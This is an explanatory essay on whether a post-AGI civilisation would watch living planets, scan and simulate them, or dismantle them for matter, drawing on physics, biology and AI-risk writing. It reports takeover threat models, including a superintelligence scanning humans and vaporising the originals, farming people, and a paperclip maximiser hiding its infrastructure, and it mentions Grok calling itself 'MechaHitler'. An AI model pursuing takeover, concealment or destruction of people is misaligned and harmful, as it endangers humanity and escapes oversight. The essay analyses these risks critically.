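# Would a post-AGI civilisation observe natural life, or simulate it?

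## The question and the choices open to an advanced civilisation

A post-AGI (artificial general intelligence) civilisation has built, or consists of, machines that can do all intellectual work better than biological minds. Writers on the future of AI and on extraterrestrial life have asked how such a civilisation would treat living things that it did not make and does not depend on. Some expect it to observe them because natural life is interesting, while others expect it to simulate them because a copy in a computer is easier to keep and experiment on. In either case, the living things may or may not survive being studied.

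Suppose machines from such a civilisation arrive at a planet with oceans, microbes and animals, where no animal has built a radio or a telescope. The machines can make more machines using rock and sunlight, so nothing on the planet can stop them, and they need nothing that lives there. They have five policies to choose from.

| Policy | How the civilisation learns about the life | What happens to the planet |
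| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch it in place | From the living original, for as long as it lasts | Stays as it is |
| Scan it and leave it | From a record and from simulations, with the original still there for comparison | Stays as it is |
| Scan it and then use its matter | From the record alone | Becomes machinery, fuel or something else |
| Use its matter without a record | It does not | Becomes machinery, fuel or something else |
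| Ignore it | It does not | Depends on what else the civilisation is doing nearby |

A civilisation could combine these policies. The machines might move a few thousand animals to an orbiting habitat and take the planet apart, which would subject nearly all of its life to one of the harsher policies. Watching life in place could also include taking samples, provided the losses are too small to alter the populations.

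A civilisation that ignores a planet may still kill the life on it. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on machines that are indifferent to people, points out that such a machine could kill living things without touching them. If it surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a mass of collectors that captures most of a star's light, the Earth would freeze. So life on an ignored planet survives only while the civilisation has no large projects nearby.

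### Two questions in one phrase

"Observe or simulate?" combines two separate questions, how to learn about life and what to do with the matter it occupies. People who answer only the first often think they have answered both.

A superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people at everything) could value the information in life on Earth without keeping anyone alive. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that it would preserve humanity because patterns that nobody has computed are scarce. Stars and gas planets have little complexity, and life on Earth, including human civilisation, is the largest known concentration of it. A superintelligence that wiped out humanity would lose patterns that might have helped it with its goals. Even if all these premises are true, they show only that the machine would want the information, not that the information has to stay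 in living bodies. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a machine that records how people's atoms used to be arranged, keeps the file as a record of the old Earth, and keeps no people. Both machines could find exactly the same things interesting, and whether anyone lives would depend on whether a record can replace the original, which is a factual question about life and measurement.

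A civilisation could simulate an ocean a million times and leave the real one intact. It might even have a reason to preserve the original, which is the only thing it can check the simulations against. We therefore can't infer our extinction from the claim that such a civilisation would simulate us, or our survival from the claim that it would find us interesting.

Sparing also comes in degrees. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which roughly estimates how many people would die if machines seized power, ranks three options by how much the machines would have to give up. Preserving the Earth would require the most, keeping people physically alive would require less, and keeping them only as uploads, meaning copies of their minds that run on computers, would require the least. A machine with a very faint concern for people might boil the oceans while keeping people alive in a shelter,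 so a promise to spare people would not guarantee that whales survived.

The policies also differ in which options they leave open. A civilisation that watches a planet can still scan it a century later, and one that has scanned a planet and left it intact can still decide to use its matter. But a civilisation that dismantles a living planet can't restore it, except perhaps from a record good enough to rebuild from. A civilisation unsure of what it wants therefore has some reason to begin with the mild policies, though the strength of that reason depends on what it would lose by waiting.

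### The basic terms

A biosphere is all the living things on a planet, together with the surroundings they depend on.

A simulation is a computation that reproduces the behaviour of something at a chosen level of detail, set by the smallest thing it tracks. For a coastal sea, a simulation at the level of populations might hold three numbers, the tonnes of algae, shrimp and fish, with equations for how each affects the others. It could forecast a bad year for fish, but explaining how one fish finds its food would require tracking organisms. Simulating the effect of a new virus on the algae would require tracking cells, and simulating the effect of a mutation in one of the virus's proteins would require tracking molecules. Each step down adds vastly more things to track, and the simulation has to advance in shorter time steps because smaller things change faster.

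*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report on copying human brains into computers, describes a trade-off between levels of brain simulation. A low-level simulation needs an enormous amount of simple information, such as the position and type of each molecule, while a high-level one needs much less information but of a more complicated sort, such as the content of a thought. The machines therefore have to understand a shrimp quite well before they can leave out most of its detail. The claim that "they would simulate us" also means very little without a stated level, because a population-level simulation of the Earth contains no particular individuals.

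A scan is a measurement of a living system detailed enough to start a simulation from, and it may destroy the original. Neuroscientists now map every connection in a piece of brain by cutting the tissue into very thin slices, which destroys it. The machines could slice one shrimp in a million and still be leaving the planet alone, but not if they sliced them all. They could also start a simulation from invented conditions, without a scan. That might produce a plausible sea, but not a simulation of the real one.

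Computronium is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put forward the idea in 1991, and nobody has made any. It matters here because it would give a civilisation a use for almost any matter. *On Eating the Sun* refers to the physicist Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", the best computer that could be made from one kilogram of mass in one litre of space. Lloyd found that the maximum number of operations it could do per second is proportional to its energy, most of which is locked in its mass. By that measure, seawater, granite and the Sun are all raw material. The Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth, so a living planet is a very small part of the available matter.

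Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to some other goal. Final value is the value it has for its own sake. Horses had both for people until cars replaced them and only the final value remained. *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that the number of horses then fell dramatically, and that those left are kept because some people like having them around. The instrumental value of resources is more durable. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) argues that more matter, energy and computation help with nearly every goal, whether happiness, knowledge or beauty, so a civilisation will probably want them whatever else it wants.

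Final value does not determine a policy by itself, because the policy depends on what in particular is valued for its own sake. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another answer on the site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of the botfly, whose larvae eat their way out of a living host. Plenty of people who love nature would give the host an anaesthetic if they could. A civilisation that loved animals and hated pain might leave the planet full of life but change nearly every species on it.

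### The least energy that computing needs

Whether a simulation is cheap depends in part on a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961. Erasing one bit of information, in surroundings at temperature T, takes at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The reasoning is short. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and an erased bit has one, so erasure lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T means adding heat equal to T times k ln 2. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) cites an experiment of 2012 that confirmed the result.

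At 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, the formula gives 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of the radiation that fills empty space, it gives 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at 300 K and 3.5 × 10²² bits at 3 K.

A civilisation cannot collect that factor of a hundred just by refrigerating its computers, because cooling something below its surroundings itself takes work. It has to send its waste heat to a place that is already cold, and cold radiators are slow. Radiated heat goes with the fourth power of temperature, so an ideal radiator at 3 K sheds a hundred million times less heat per square metre than one at 300 K. Since each erasure costs a hundred times less, a square metre of radiator supports about a million times fewer erasures per second. (This is arithmetic again, and it flatters the cold radiator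 by ignoring the background radiation that falls on it.)

The limit applies to erasing information, which some computation avoids. John von Neumann reputedly thought that every elementary operation had to dissipate energy. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* credits Landauer with the correction that only logically irreversible operations, whose inputs cannot be worked out from their outputs, have to do so. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost the information about which pair it was. A reversible version keeps both inputs and flips a third bit if both are 1, so running it twice restores all three bits to their original values.

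Whole programs can run reversibly. The machine stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps until its memory is back in its starting state. This takes extra memory and time. Molecular simulations suit the method better than most programs because the basic laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards in time. A model that tracks only the number of fish can't be run backwards from that number, because many different pasts lead to the same count.

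A reversible simulation of a biosphere would still use some energy. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a computer needs blank memory, and blanking N bits takes N times kT ln 2 of energy. It also needs to correct errors, which is irreversible. Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, calculates the entropy that reversible computers generate at any finite temperature, so the rate at which a machine can shed heat limits how fast it can compute. Reversible computing can therefore reduce a simulation's energy use far below what a count of its operations would suggest, by an amount that depends on how much memory the civilisation has and how long it is willing to wait.

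Physicists have also disputed how much the temperature matters. Sandberg and colleagues reasoned that the universe will cool to about 10⁻³⁰ K, and that a civilisation could do some 10³⁰ times more computing if it slept until then. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) replies that erasure consumes negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit, whatever the temperature outside. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power erasures until the two reach the same temperature, and the universe is still full of such differences. The paper argues that a civilisation therefore gains nothing by waiting before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and exhausted it. I find the reply convincing as thermodynamics, and it is bad for the planet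 because it removes a reason to delay using the planet's matter.

A dormant civilisation might leave a living world alone for a trillion years, but one that wants negentropy now has a use for all the matter it can reach.

### Where the question comes up

The question comes up in the debate about why nobody has seen any aliens, known as the Fermi question. Sandberg and colleagues sort the usual answers into three groups: humans are alone, aliens exist but have not come here, or aliens are here and do not interact in any obvious way. They also draw on their earlier argument that a civilisation with the resources of one solar system could send machines to nearly every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. If a civilisation did that long ago, it has already had to decide how to treat the Earth. The zoo hypothesis, in which aliens watch and keep their distance, and the transcension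 hypothesis, in which they turn inward to ever denser computing, are both guesses about that decision.

The question also arises in the debate on whether a superintelligence built on Earth would keep people alive. Some hope that a curious machine would. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* finds this hope in the plans of Elon Musk's laboratory xAI. Others expect a machine to leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers that a machine that lets some sunlight reach the Earth has slightly less for everything else, and will accept that loss only if it cares about something that lives there.

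### The order of the steps

The choice between observing natural life and simulating it depends first on what the civilisation wants. If it values living animals for their own sake, a simulation is no substitute, even if it takes few resources to run. If it wants only knowledge, it may have no use for the animals once the simulation is accurate enough. The next step is to find out how accurate that is, by separating what the machines can compute from what they can learn only by observing real animals. This determines how detailed the simulation must be, which has to be known before anyone can estimate the resources it would need.

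We then need to compare the resources a simulation would use with those the civilisation would give up by leaving the planet alone. A civilisation with enough resources to do both never has to choose between them. Since this reasoning is about minds nobody has met, we also need to check it against the only evidence available, which is that the stars appear to shine undisturbed. Only then does it make sense to ask what living things on a planet like ours should expect.

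## Establishing what the civilisation wants from living things

People who expect an advanced civilisation to find life interesting seldom say what it would want from living things. It could want at least six things, and a simulation would provide some of them better than others.

The machines might want to learn the general laws of biology, such as how cells divide or why predators are rarer than their prey. A law holds for every member of a class, so they can learn it from a sample and test it in a simulation. Once they understand the law, they will learn nothing more about it by observing more organisms.

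A post-AGI civilisation might want to predict other civilisations. If its machines expect to meet rivals near distant stars, they have a reason to study what sort of minds evolution tends to produce and what those minds build. The Earth is only one example, however long they watch it. Accurate simulations with different starting conditions would serve this purpose better because they would supply thousands of examples, although the machines would still need the real Earth to check them against.

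The civilisation might want new designs, such as an enzyme or a venom. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that people are only starting to catch up with natural selection in organic chemistry, and machines might also have something to learn there. A file that describes a venom molecule is as useful to an engineer as the snail that makes it. But the scan would have to capture molecular detail, which is far more than most general laws require. Living things keep evolving new molecules, but so slowly that machines that had learned the chemistry could probably search faster by themselves.

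A civilisation that began on Earth might want a historical record of its origins, but it could keep one without keeping anything alive. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines one machine that preserves human brains in amber, and another whose probes meet aliens who buy a copy of the record and run the people in it for their own purposes. A collector might insist on originals, as museums do, but originals need not be alive either, as with the butterflies in a museum.

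Continuing novelty is harder to copy. A scan records a planet only up to the moment it is made. A civilisation that wants to see what happens next could run the scan forward as a simulation, but small errors would grow until the simulated planet had a different history from the one the real planet would have had. The simulation would be good enough for an observer who enjoys any surprising history, but it wouldn't help one who wants to know what these particular animals will do.

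Finally, the civilisation might care about the organisms themselves. Copying a whale does nothing for the whale. But this concern would protect the whales in the sea only if the civilisation cared about those particular whales, or about wild nature as it stands. A civilisation that cared about the species might settle for frozen embryos and a small herd. One that wanted as much happy whale life as possible might prefer to simulate whales, if simulated whales can be happy and need fewer resources than real ones. It would then have a reason to convert the ocean into computers.

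### Musk's argument from curiosity

Elon Musk has made the best-known case that curiosity would protect people. He launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, and Dezeen, citing Reuters, reported that he hoped to make AI safe by making it curious instead of programming it with morality. Two days later he said that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as adding that humanity is probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the Solar System combined. He distrusted programmed morality because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use, and Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes this worry with some sympathy.

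Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a machine that wants to understand the universe has to exist and be curious, so it will spread intelligence and be curious about where humanity goes, among other things. Eliminating humanity would yield only a very small number of extra robots, all alike, and the machine would lose the information associated with humanity and never see how people might have developed. Musk also pointed out that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set up protected zones for them. He called this a matter of probabilities, and said he did not expect people to remain in control of machines vastly more intelligent than they are.

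The company's own statements are shorter and slightly different. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and filed for a stock market listing that May. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* quotes the filing's claim that AI helps the company "to understand the true nature of the universe". According to ChainCatcher, the filing also describes Grok, xAI's model, as a truth-seeking AI based on Musk's mission of helping humanity understand the universe.

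Whether humans must do the understanding matters a great deal. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, observes that the goal of having humans understand the universe requires humans. If any mind will do, the easiest answer to where humanity will go is "nowhere", because a universe without people has less in it to understand. The filing's description of Grok has the first, safer goal, but in the interview Musk relied on the machine's own curiosity.

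Musk has continued to make this argument, but he no longer relies on it alone. *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that in an interview broadcast in October 2026 he again hoped for a curious AI, which might prefer to see humanity develop and spread to several planets. In an edited Chinese version of the same conversation, Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), the machines watch people from a distance, as if people were chimpanzees in a nature reserve. By December he also wanted to build American values into AI, including freedom of thought and action, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). Those are moral values that somebody has chosen, which he had hoped to avoid in 2023.

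### From "interesting" to "kept"

The usual mistake in arguments about curious machines is to pass from "life is interesting" to "this life will be kept". Between the two lies a comparison that Musk makes only in part. Let L be everything the civilisation would still gain from a living planet, R what it would gain from a record and simulations once the planet was gone, and U what it would gain by using the planet's matter for something else. It does better by keeping the planet only if

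L > R + U

If life is interesting, L is greater than zero, but that is compatible with any answer. Musk's remark about the small number of extra robots is an argument that U is small. His remark about lost information relies on R being close to zero, since a machine that scanned everyone first would keep much of that information.

Musk's comparison of the Earth with Mars has no bearing on the inequality, because a machine that took the Earth apart would not be trying to make a second Mars. Patel raised this by asking Musk why the machine would not be more interested in whatever it could turn people into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot are not very interesting. Zvi replies that a machine that cared about variety could make its robots different from one another.

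### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published a detailed reply within a week of xAI's launch. He started with fruit flies, which interest many scientists but rarely benefit from that interest.

His first point is that being interested in something is different from caring about its welfare. A curious machine might find suffering more interesting than flourishing. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and prod them to see what happened. In each case L is large and the machine has good reason to keep people alive, so a comparison that favours living people would not guarantee them a life anyone would want.

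Interest also runs out. Alexander recalls that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. He is plainly right about interest in general laws, because L falls as the machine learns. His point is weaker if the machine wants novelty, because human history doesn't repeat itself the way a rat colony can. But a machine that thought a thousand times faster than people would wait a thousand years of its own time for each year of human news, and it could fill the wait by designing something else to watch. Alexander suggests that sentient lizard-people would start to look more interesting after enough time with humans, though a machine with a spare planet could have both humans and lizard-people.

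He then argues that leaving society intact is an inefficient way to study it. The machine could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and run a great many simulations of people in contrived situations. It can stop a simulation, change one cause and run it again, whereas a real society runs once, at its own speed, with thousands of causes acting together. Many questions also need little detail. Alexander's example is the computer game SimCity, which can show where a new road will jam even though its citizens are little more than sets of preferences about traffic. In the terms used above, R comes close to L for a small fraction of the resources that the real society occupies. This holds only if the questions are general and the machine has learned the right principles from its sample.

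Putting these points together, Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would:

1. scan all humans and vaporise the originals as unnecessary and inconvenient;
2. use the scans to run many low-detail simulations, and perhaps a few detailed ones, to learn the general principles of intelligent life;
3. simulate a trillion entities that resemble intelligent life, to see whether their neural networks settle into interesting states;
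4. lose interest, and take the Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator.

He tells this partly as a joke (a congress of superintelligent AIs cancels the accelerator halfway through), and it is a guess about a kind of mind nobody has met. Still, it would make sense for such a machine to record people thoroughly before destroying them. The scan is its last chance to collect anything, and a full record could answer questions it has not yet thought of. That is a reason to scan everyone, even though by his own account a few thousand dissections would reveal the principles.

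Alexander also doubts that anyone could give a machine the curiosity Musk has in mind. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals produce the same behaviour during training. A machine that sends probes to the moons of Neptune may want to know the position of every atom in the Solar System, a goal it could best achieve by emptying the Solar System. A machine drawn to complexity would, under some formal definitions, prefer random noise to people. Even a machine curious about people might find fingerprints their least predictable feature and grow a trillion fingers in vats.

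xAI has already had trouble with a much simpler goal. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* recounts that when the company told Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. That failure concerned what a chatbot said in 2025, and it is weak evidence about the final goals of a superintelligence. It does show that an instruction to seek the truth can produce something its developers did not intend.

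### Why existing life is rarely the best source

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a superintelligence would feel curiosity. Chess programs win without any drive to win, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a machine could likewise investigate the world without being fascinated by it. Their stronger objection is that even if a civilisation were fascinated, and valued something that life provides, existing living things would almost never be the best arrangement of matter for providing it. This objection would hold even if scanning were impossible, because it depends on what else the machine could build.

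They use the example of a machine that values symmetry, chosen because the word sounds less noble than "truth" or "beauty". People have symmetrical bodies and manufacture car wheels, which are even more symmetrical, but the machine wouldn't need to keep people for either reason. It could rearrange a person's atoms into something more symmetrical, and it could make wheels in factories that employ nobody.

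Suppose the machine has an odd notion of symmetry by which human bodies score extremely well. The people now alive are still not the most symmetrical possible, so the machine would do better to clone the most symmetrical person it could find, or to engineer an improved version. It would store these people using as little space and material as possible, to make room for more. Defending the machine as a protector of humanity therefore requires one lucky assumption after another, and even if they all held, the machine would be farming humans.

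*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes its evidence from farming. People have no better way to make eggs than to have hens lay them, and those who cared mainly about the number of eggs kept hens in very unpleasant conditions because that was cheapest. Breeders replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with faster layers, and with meat birds whose breasts grow so large that some cannot walk. Farmers decide which cattle may mate, and several companies are now trying to make beef without cows. The book points out that the pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, and could not come from wanting eggs.

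According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber expected an AI that liked simplicity to grow fond of people, because people are skilled at making things simple. That reason would not hold for a post-AGI civilisation, whose own machines would be far better at it. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a preference for truth would not lead an AI to keep people happy, healthy and free, because such people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

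The farming examples are strong evidence about single products, where more is always better and one hen is as good as another, but weaker evidence about a civilisation that values variety. If each additional copy of the best arrangement adds less than the one before, the millionth planet of it may add very little, and U is only the value of that last planet. Musk's point about identical robots needs this assumption, which is reasonable but helps him less than he supposes. A civilisation that values variety would compare life on Earth with the next new thing it could design, and the number of possible designs is vast. But no design can have a history of evolving without a designer, so a civilisation that needed things it had not made itself could not get them by building better ones.

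### The case for preserving complexity

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that every advanced civilisation would need sources of new patterns, such as living things, whatever its goals. The essay treats learning as compression. Training a language model, for example, packs the patterns in a huge body of text into the numbers that make up the model. An agent that compresses the world better has more accurate beliefs about it, and so gets more of whatever it wants. Running a simulation instead unpacks patterns the machine already has, as a chess program does when it plays against itself. The essay concludes that the machine learns nothing new this way and must get new patterns from outside.

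The essay's example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips. As it spreads through space, it may meet a rival, perhaps one that wants only to make screwdrivers, and some pattern in human civilisation might help it win. The machine can't tell in advance which pattern that will be, so it has a reason to preserve all of them. It also has a reason to keep its distance, because interfering would make its data less clean. Once it felt safe from people, it would quietly move away, build its infrastructure far from the Earth and leave an observer behind, and humanity might never find out that it existed.

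The strongest argument on this side is that L is above zero for every goal and R is close to zero. It is the strongest because it does not depend on the civilisation happening to have the right values.

The claim about R goes too far. A machine can know the rules of chess without knowing the best moves, and programs have learned to beat every human player by training only against themselves. That training can't show them whether they have the right rules, and how far this limits a simulated biosphere depends on how much biology the machines already know. The claim about rivals is weak for a different reason. Some human pattern might decide the contest, but the essay gives no reason to think this is more likely than one more planet's worth of machinery deciding it. A machine that took a full record of the Earth before dismantling it would have both the machinery and most of the patterns.

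A comment beneath the essay raises an objection similar to Yudkowsky and Soares's, that a flourishing society of happy humans is very unlikely to be the best way to arrange molecules to produce surprises. The machine might get more surprises from people it forced to be creative, a compliant engineered species, or a carefully designed chaotic mechanism. The reply is that interference contaminates the data, much as text written by one language model contaminates the training of the next.

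That argument is a fair answer to the proposal for forced labour, because the behaviour of people working to order would partly reflect the machine's own expectations. But it doesn't rule out scanning and then dismantling, since the data would already have been collected. It also makes the machine a poor guardian, because an observer that must not disturb its subjects can't cure a plague or stop a war among them. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the machine would leave people alone.

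### Islanders, Mars probes and chimpanzees

As evidence for its prediction, the essay argues that people protect untouched complexity more because they have become more powerful. They shield the Nicobar islanders from contact, sterilise Mars probes, and have a strong environmental movement. These examples support the prediction only if people do these things out of curiosity, because a civilisation could have our curiosity without our morals.

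One way to tell whether a civilisation protects living things out of curiosity or for moral reasons is to ask whom it keeps out. If it were motivated by curiosity, it would make an exception for researchers. People who left isolated islanders alone in order to learn from them would send in anthropologists with cameras and keep everyone else away. The usual reasons for avoiding contact are moral: visitors carry diseases to which the islanders have no immunity, and some islanders have made clear that they want no visitors. These reasons apply to anthropologists as much as to tourists.

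The Mars probes are a better example for the essay. Space agencies sterilise them mainly so that microbes from Earth do not spoil the search for Martian ones, which is the same concern for clean data that the essay attributes to a superintelligence. But the rule protects a measurement, and agencies can follow it without caring how a Martian microbe fares. It has also been easy to keep while no one had another use for the planet. Musk's company wants to settle Mars, and settlers would bring their microbes. If they go, people will have given up some of the cleanest data in the Solar System to have somewhere to live.

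Environmentalists have mixed motives, including human health and the love of landscapes, and the essay offers no evidence that a wish for data is the main one. It also includes only cases where growing power led to protection, leaving out factory farms, which the same growth in power produced.

People have protected chimpanzees, Musk's example, in reserves and have also used them as laboratory animals. Curiosity explains the laboratories well but the reserves poorly, since many people who support the reserves will never study a chimpanzee. The reserves are also only the land left to the animals after people took what they wanted, and Patel objected that people trying to understand the universe have shown no wish to expand the chimpanzees' range.

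The essay proposes to test its hypothesis by looking for a preference for complexity in present and future AI models. To be relevant to whether living things would survive, the test would have to offer a model a complete record of some species and then check whether the model would still give up anything to keep the animals alive.

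## Working out what must be observed and what can be computed

A simulation needs a starting state and laws that determine how each state leads to the next. A civilisation that knew physics perfectly would know all the laws that living things obey, but it wouldn't know what lives on a particular planet.

### What physics leaves open

The machines could work out a good deal about life from physics, without going to look at it. Oxygen spreads through still tissue so slowly that an animal more than a few millimetres thick usually needs some way to move it around. Water resists every fast swimmer in the same way, which is why tuna and dolphins separately evolved similar shapes. The machines could also, in principle, calculate how a protein folds and what it sticks to from the order of its amino acids.

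A post-AGI civilisation could not calculate which proteins it would find in living things. A chain of 300 amino acids, each of one of 20 kinds, can have about 10³⁹⁰ different sequences, and almost none of them have ever occurred in life on Earth. Which ones occur depends on chance mutations in organisms that happened to survive. Partnerships between species also depend on chance. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from bacteria that another microbe took in more than a billion years ago, and the laws of physics did not make that meeting inevitable. Cultures depend on chance even more. Male humpback whales copy songs from one another and the songs change over the years, so no calculation from first principles would produce this season's song.

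If the machines tried to recover the accidents by simulating the Earth from its formation, they would get a biosphere, but almost certainly a different one. A single radioactive decay can cause a mutation, and quantum mechanics gives only the probability that the decay will happen. Even if one run in an enormous number matched our Earth, the machines could recognise it only if they already had a description of our planet.

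They therefore have to look at the planet before they can simulate it. Simulation can only replace the watching that comes afterwards.

That first look would have to be long as well as thorough. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that neuroscientists can take as long as they like to map a preserved brain, but can record its activity only while the animal is alive. In every species they survey, the recordings last less than a hundredth of the animal's life. The machines could save time by measuring many individuals at once. If they measured ten thousand oaks of different ages, they would learn within a year most of how an oak grows over five centuries.

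### What a library of genomes would hold

Genomes take up surprisingly little space. Suppose the machines store one genome for each of about 10⁷ species, with an average length of 10⁹ base pairs. Each base pair is one of four kinds, so it takes 2 bits:

10⁷ species × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹⁶ bits

That is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 2,500 terabytes, which would fit on about a hundred large hard drives. The arithmetic is this reference's own, and both inputs are round guesses. Counting every kind of microbe could multiply the number of species many times, but a typical bacterial genome is hundreds of times shorter than the average assumed here. Storing the DNA of every individual organism would take far more space.

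The machines could not bring back a mouse from this archive alone. A mouse's skin cells and nerve cells carry the same genome but differ in which genes are active, and the archive does not record that difference. The archive also contains no cells. When researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made bacteria with synthetic genomes, they had to put the DNA into existing cells.

Development also depends on conditions outside the genome. In many turtles, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. Young songbirds learn their songs from adults, so the first birds raised from the archive would have nobody to learn from. The archive also leaves out how many of each species there are, where they live, and what eats what. Even the genetic record is incomplete, because one genome per species omits the differences between individuals on which natural selection acts.

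These missing parts could take up much more storage than the genomes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging one mouse brain finely enough to trace its wiring would produce about an exabyte of data, 400 times the size of the whole genome archive. One human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a million times the size of the archive. Much of this data is redundant, and compression has already shrunk such images by up to 128 times. The machines would still need far more storage for the wiring of a few animals than for the genomes of every species.

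### The smallest cell in a computer

Biologists have tried to find out how much they need to measure before a simulated organism behaves like the real one. The most complete attempt uses JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the Venter Institute stripped down to about 500 genes. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulates its life cycle from birth to division.

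Their model tracks where things are in the cell as well as how much of each there is. It computes the cell's metabolism, the reading and copying of its genes, and its growth and division. These processes affect one another, so the simulated cell copies its DNA more slowly when its metabolism supplies fewer of the building blocks. The researchers used fluorescence images of real cells to constrain the growth, then compared the results with other measurements. The model reproduced the cell's measured doubling time, the lifetimes of its RNA messages, the distribution of its proteins and the number of its ribosomes (the structures that build proteins).

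The Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports 50 simulations, each of which kept two high-performance graphics processors busy for four to six days, for a total of about 15,000 processor hours. The real cell takes 105 minutes to grow and divide, so the simulation was between 55 and 82 times slower than the bacterium. Simulating the copying of the chromosome nearly doubled the running time until Maytin gave that task its own processor, according to the Cancer Center at Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*.

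The model does not yet include every molecular interaction, and biologists do not fully understand the cell they are modelling. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* reports that in a closely related strain, where nearly every protein is essential, the functions of about 15% of the genes are unknown. The researchers used computation to predict the molecular functions of about a quarter of the proteins those genes encode. For the rest, they had the exact sequence but still could not say what the protein was for. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* notes that biologists are also still working out how much each of several mechanisms contributes to separating the two copies of a bacterium's chromosome.

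A simulation can also match a measurement because its makers built the measurement in. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* criticises two earlier models of such cells for this. In real cells, the DNA spreads through the whole interior. The models reproduced this, but their makers had placed the ribosomes where experiments had found them, left out the other proteins, and then fitted the DNA into the remaining space, so it had nowhere else to go. Proteins and their electric charges may spread the DNA in the living cell, but those models could not have shown this.

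Modelling a whole cell in molecular detail is not yet possible, even with simplified molecules. *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model with 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules. To keep it manageable, the researchers built it at about half the real cell's diameter, or an eighth of its volume.

### Flies and worms made from wiring diagrams

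Neuroscientists can simulate a much larger organism because they work at a coarser level of detail. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps the brain and nerve cord of a fruit fly as a connectome, a record of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned this connectome into a simulation without training it on any task.

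The map contained 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. A classifier had predicted from microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and from this the researchers inferred whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets. The simulated neurons differ only in their connections. Each neuron's voltage drifts towards a resting level, incoming signals push it up or down in proportion to the number of synapses, and the neuron fires and resets when the voltage crosses a threshold. The simulation advanced in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and each run used only two processor cores and 12 gigabytes of memory. Engineers have also run fly connectomes on specialised hardware, including Intel's brain-inspired chips (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, 2025) and a single reprogrammable chip (*FPGAFly*, 2026).

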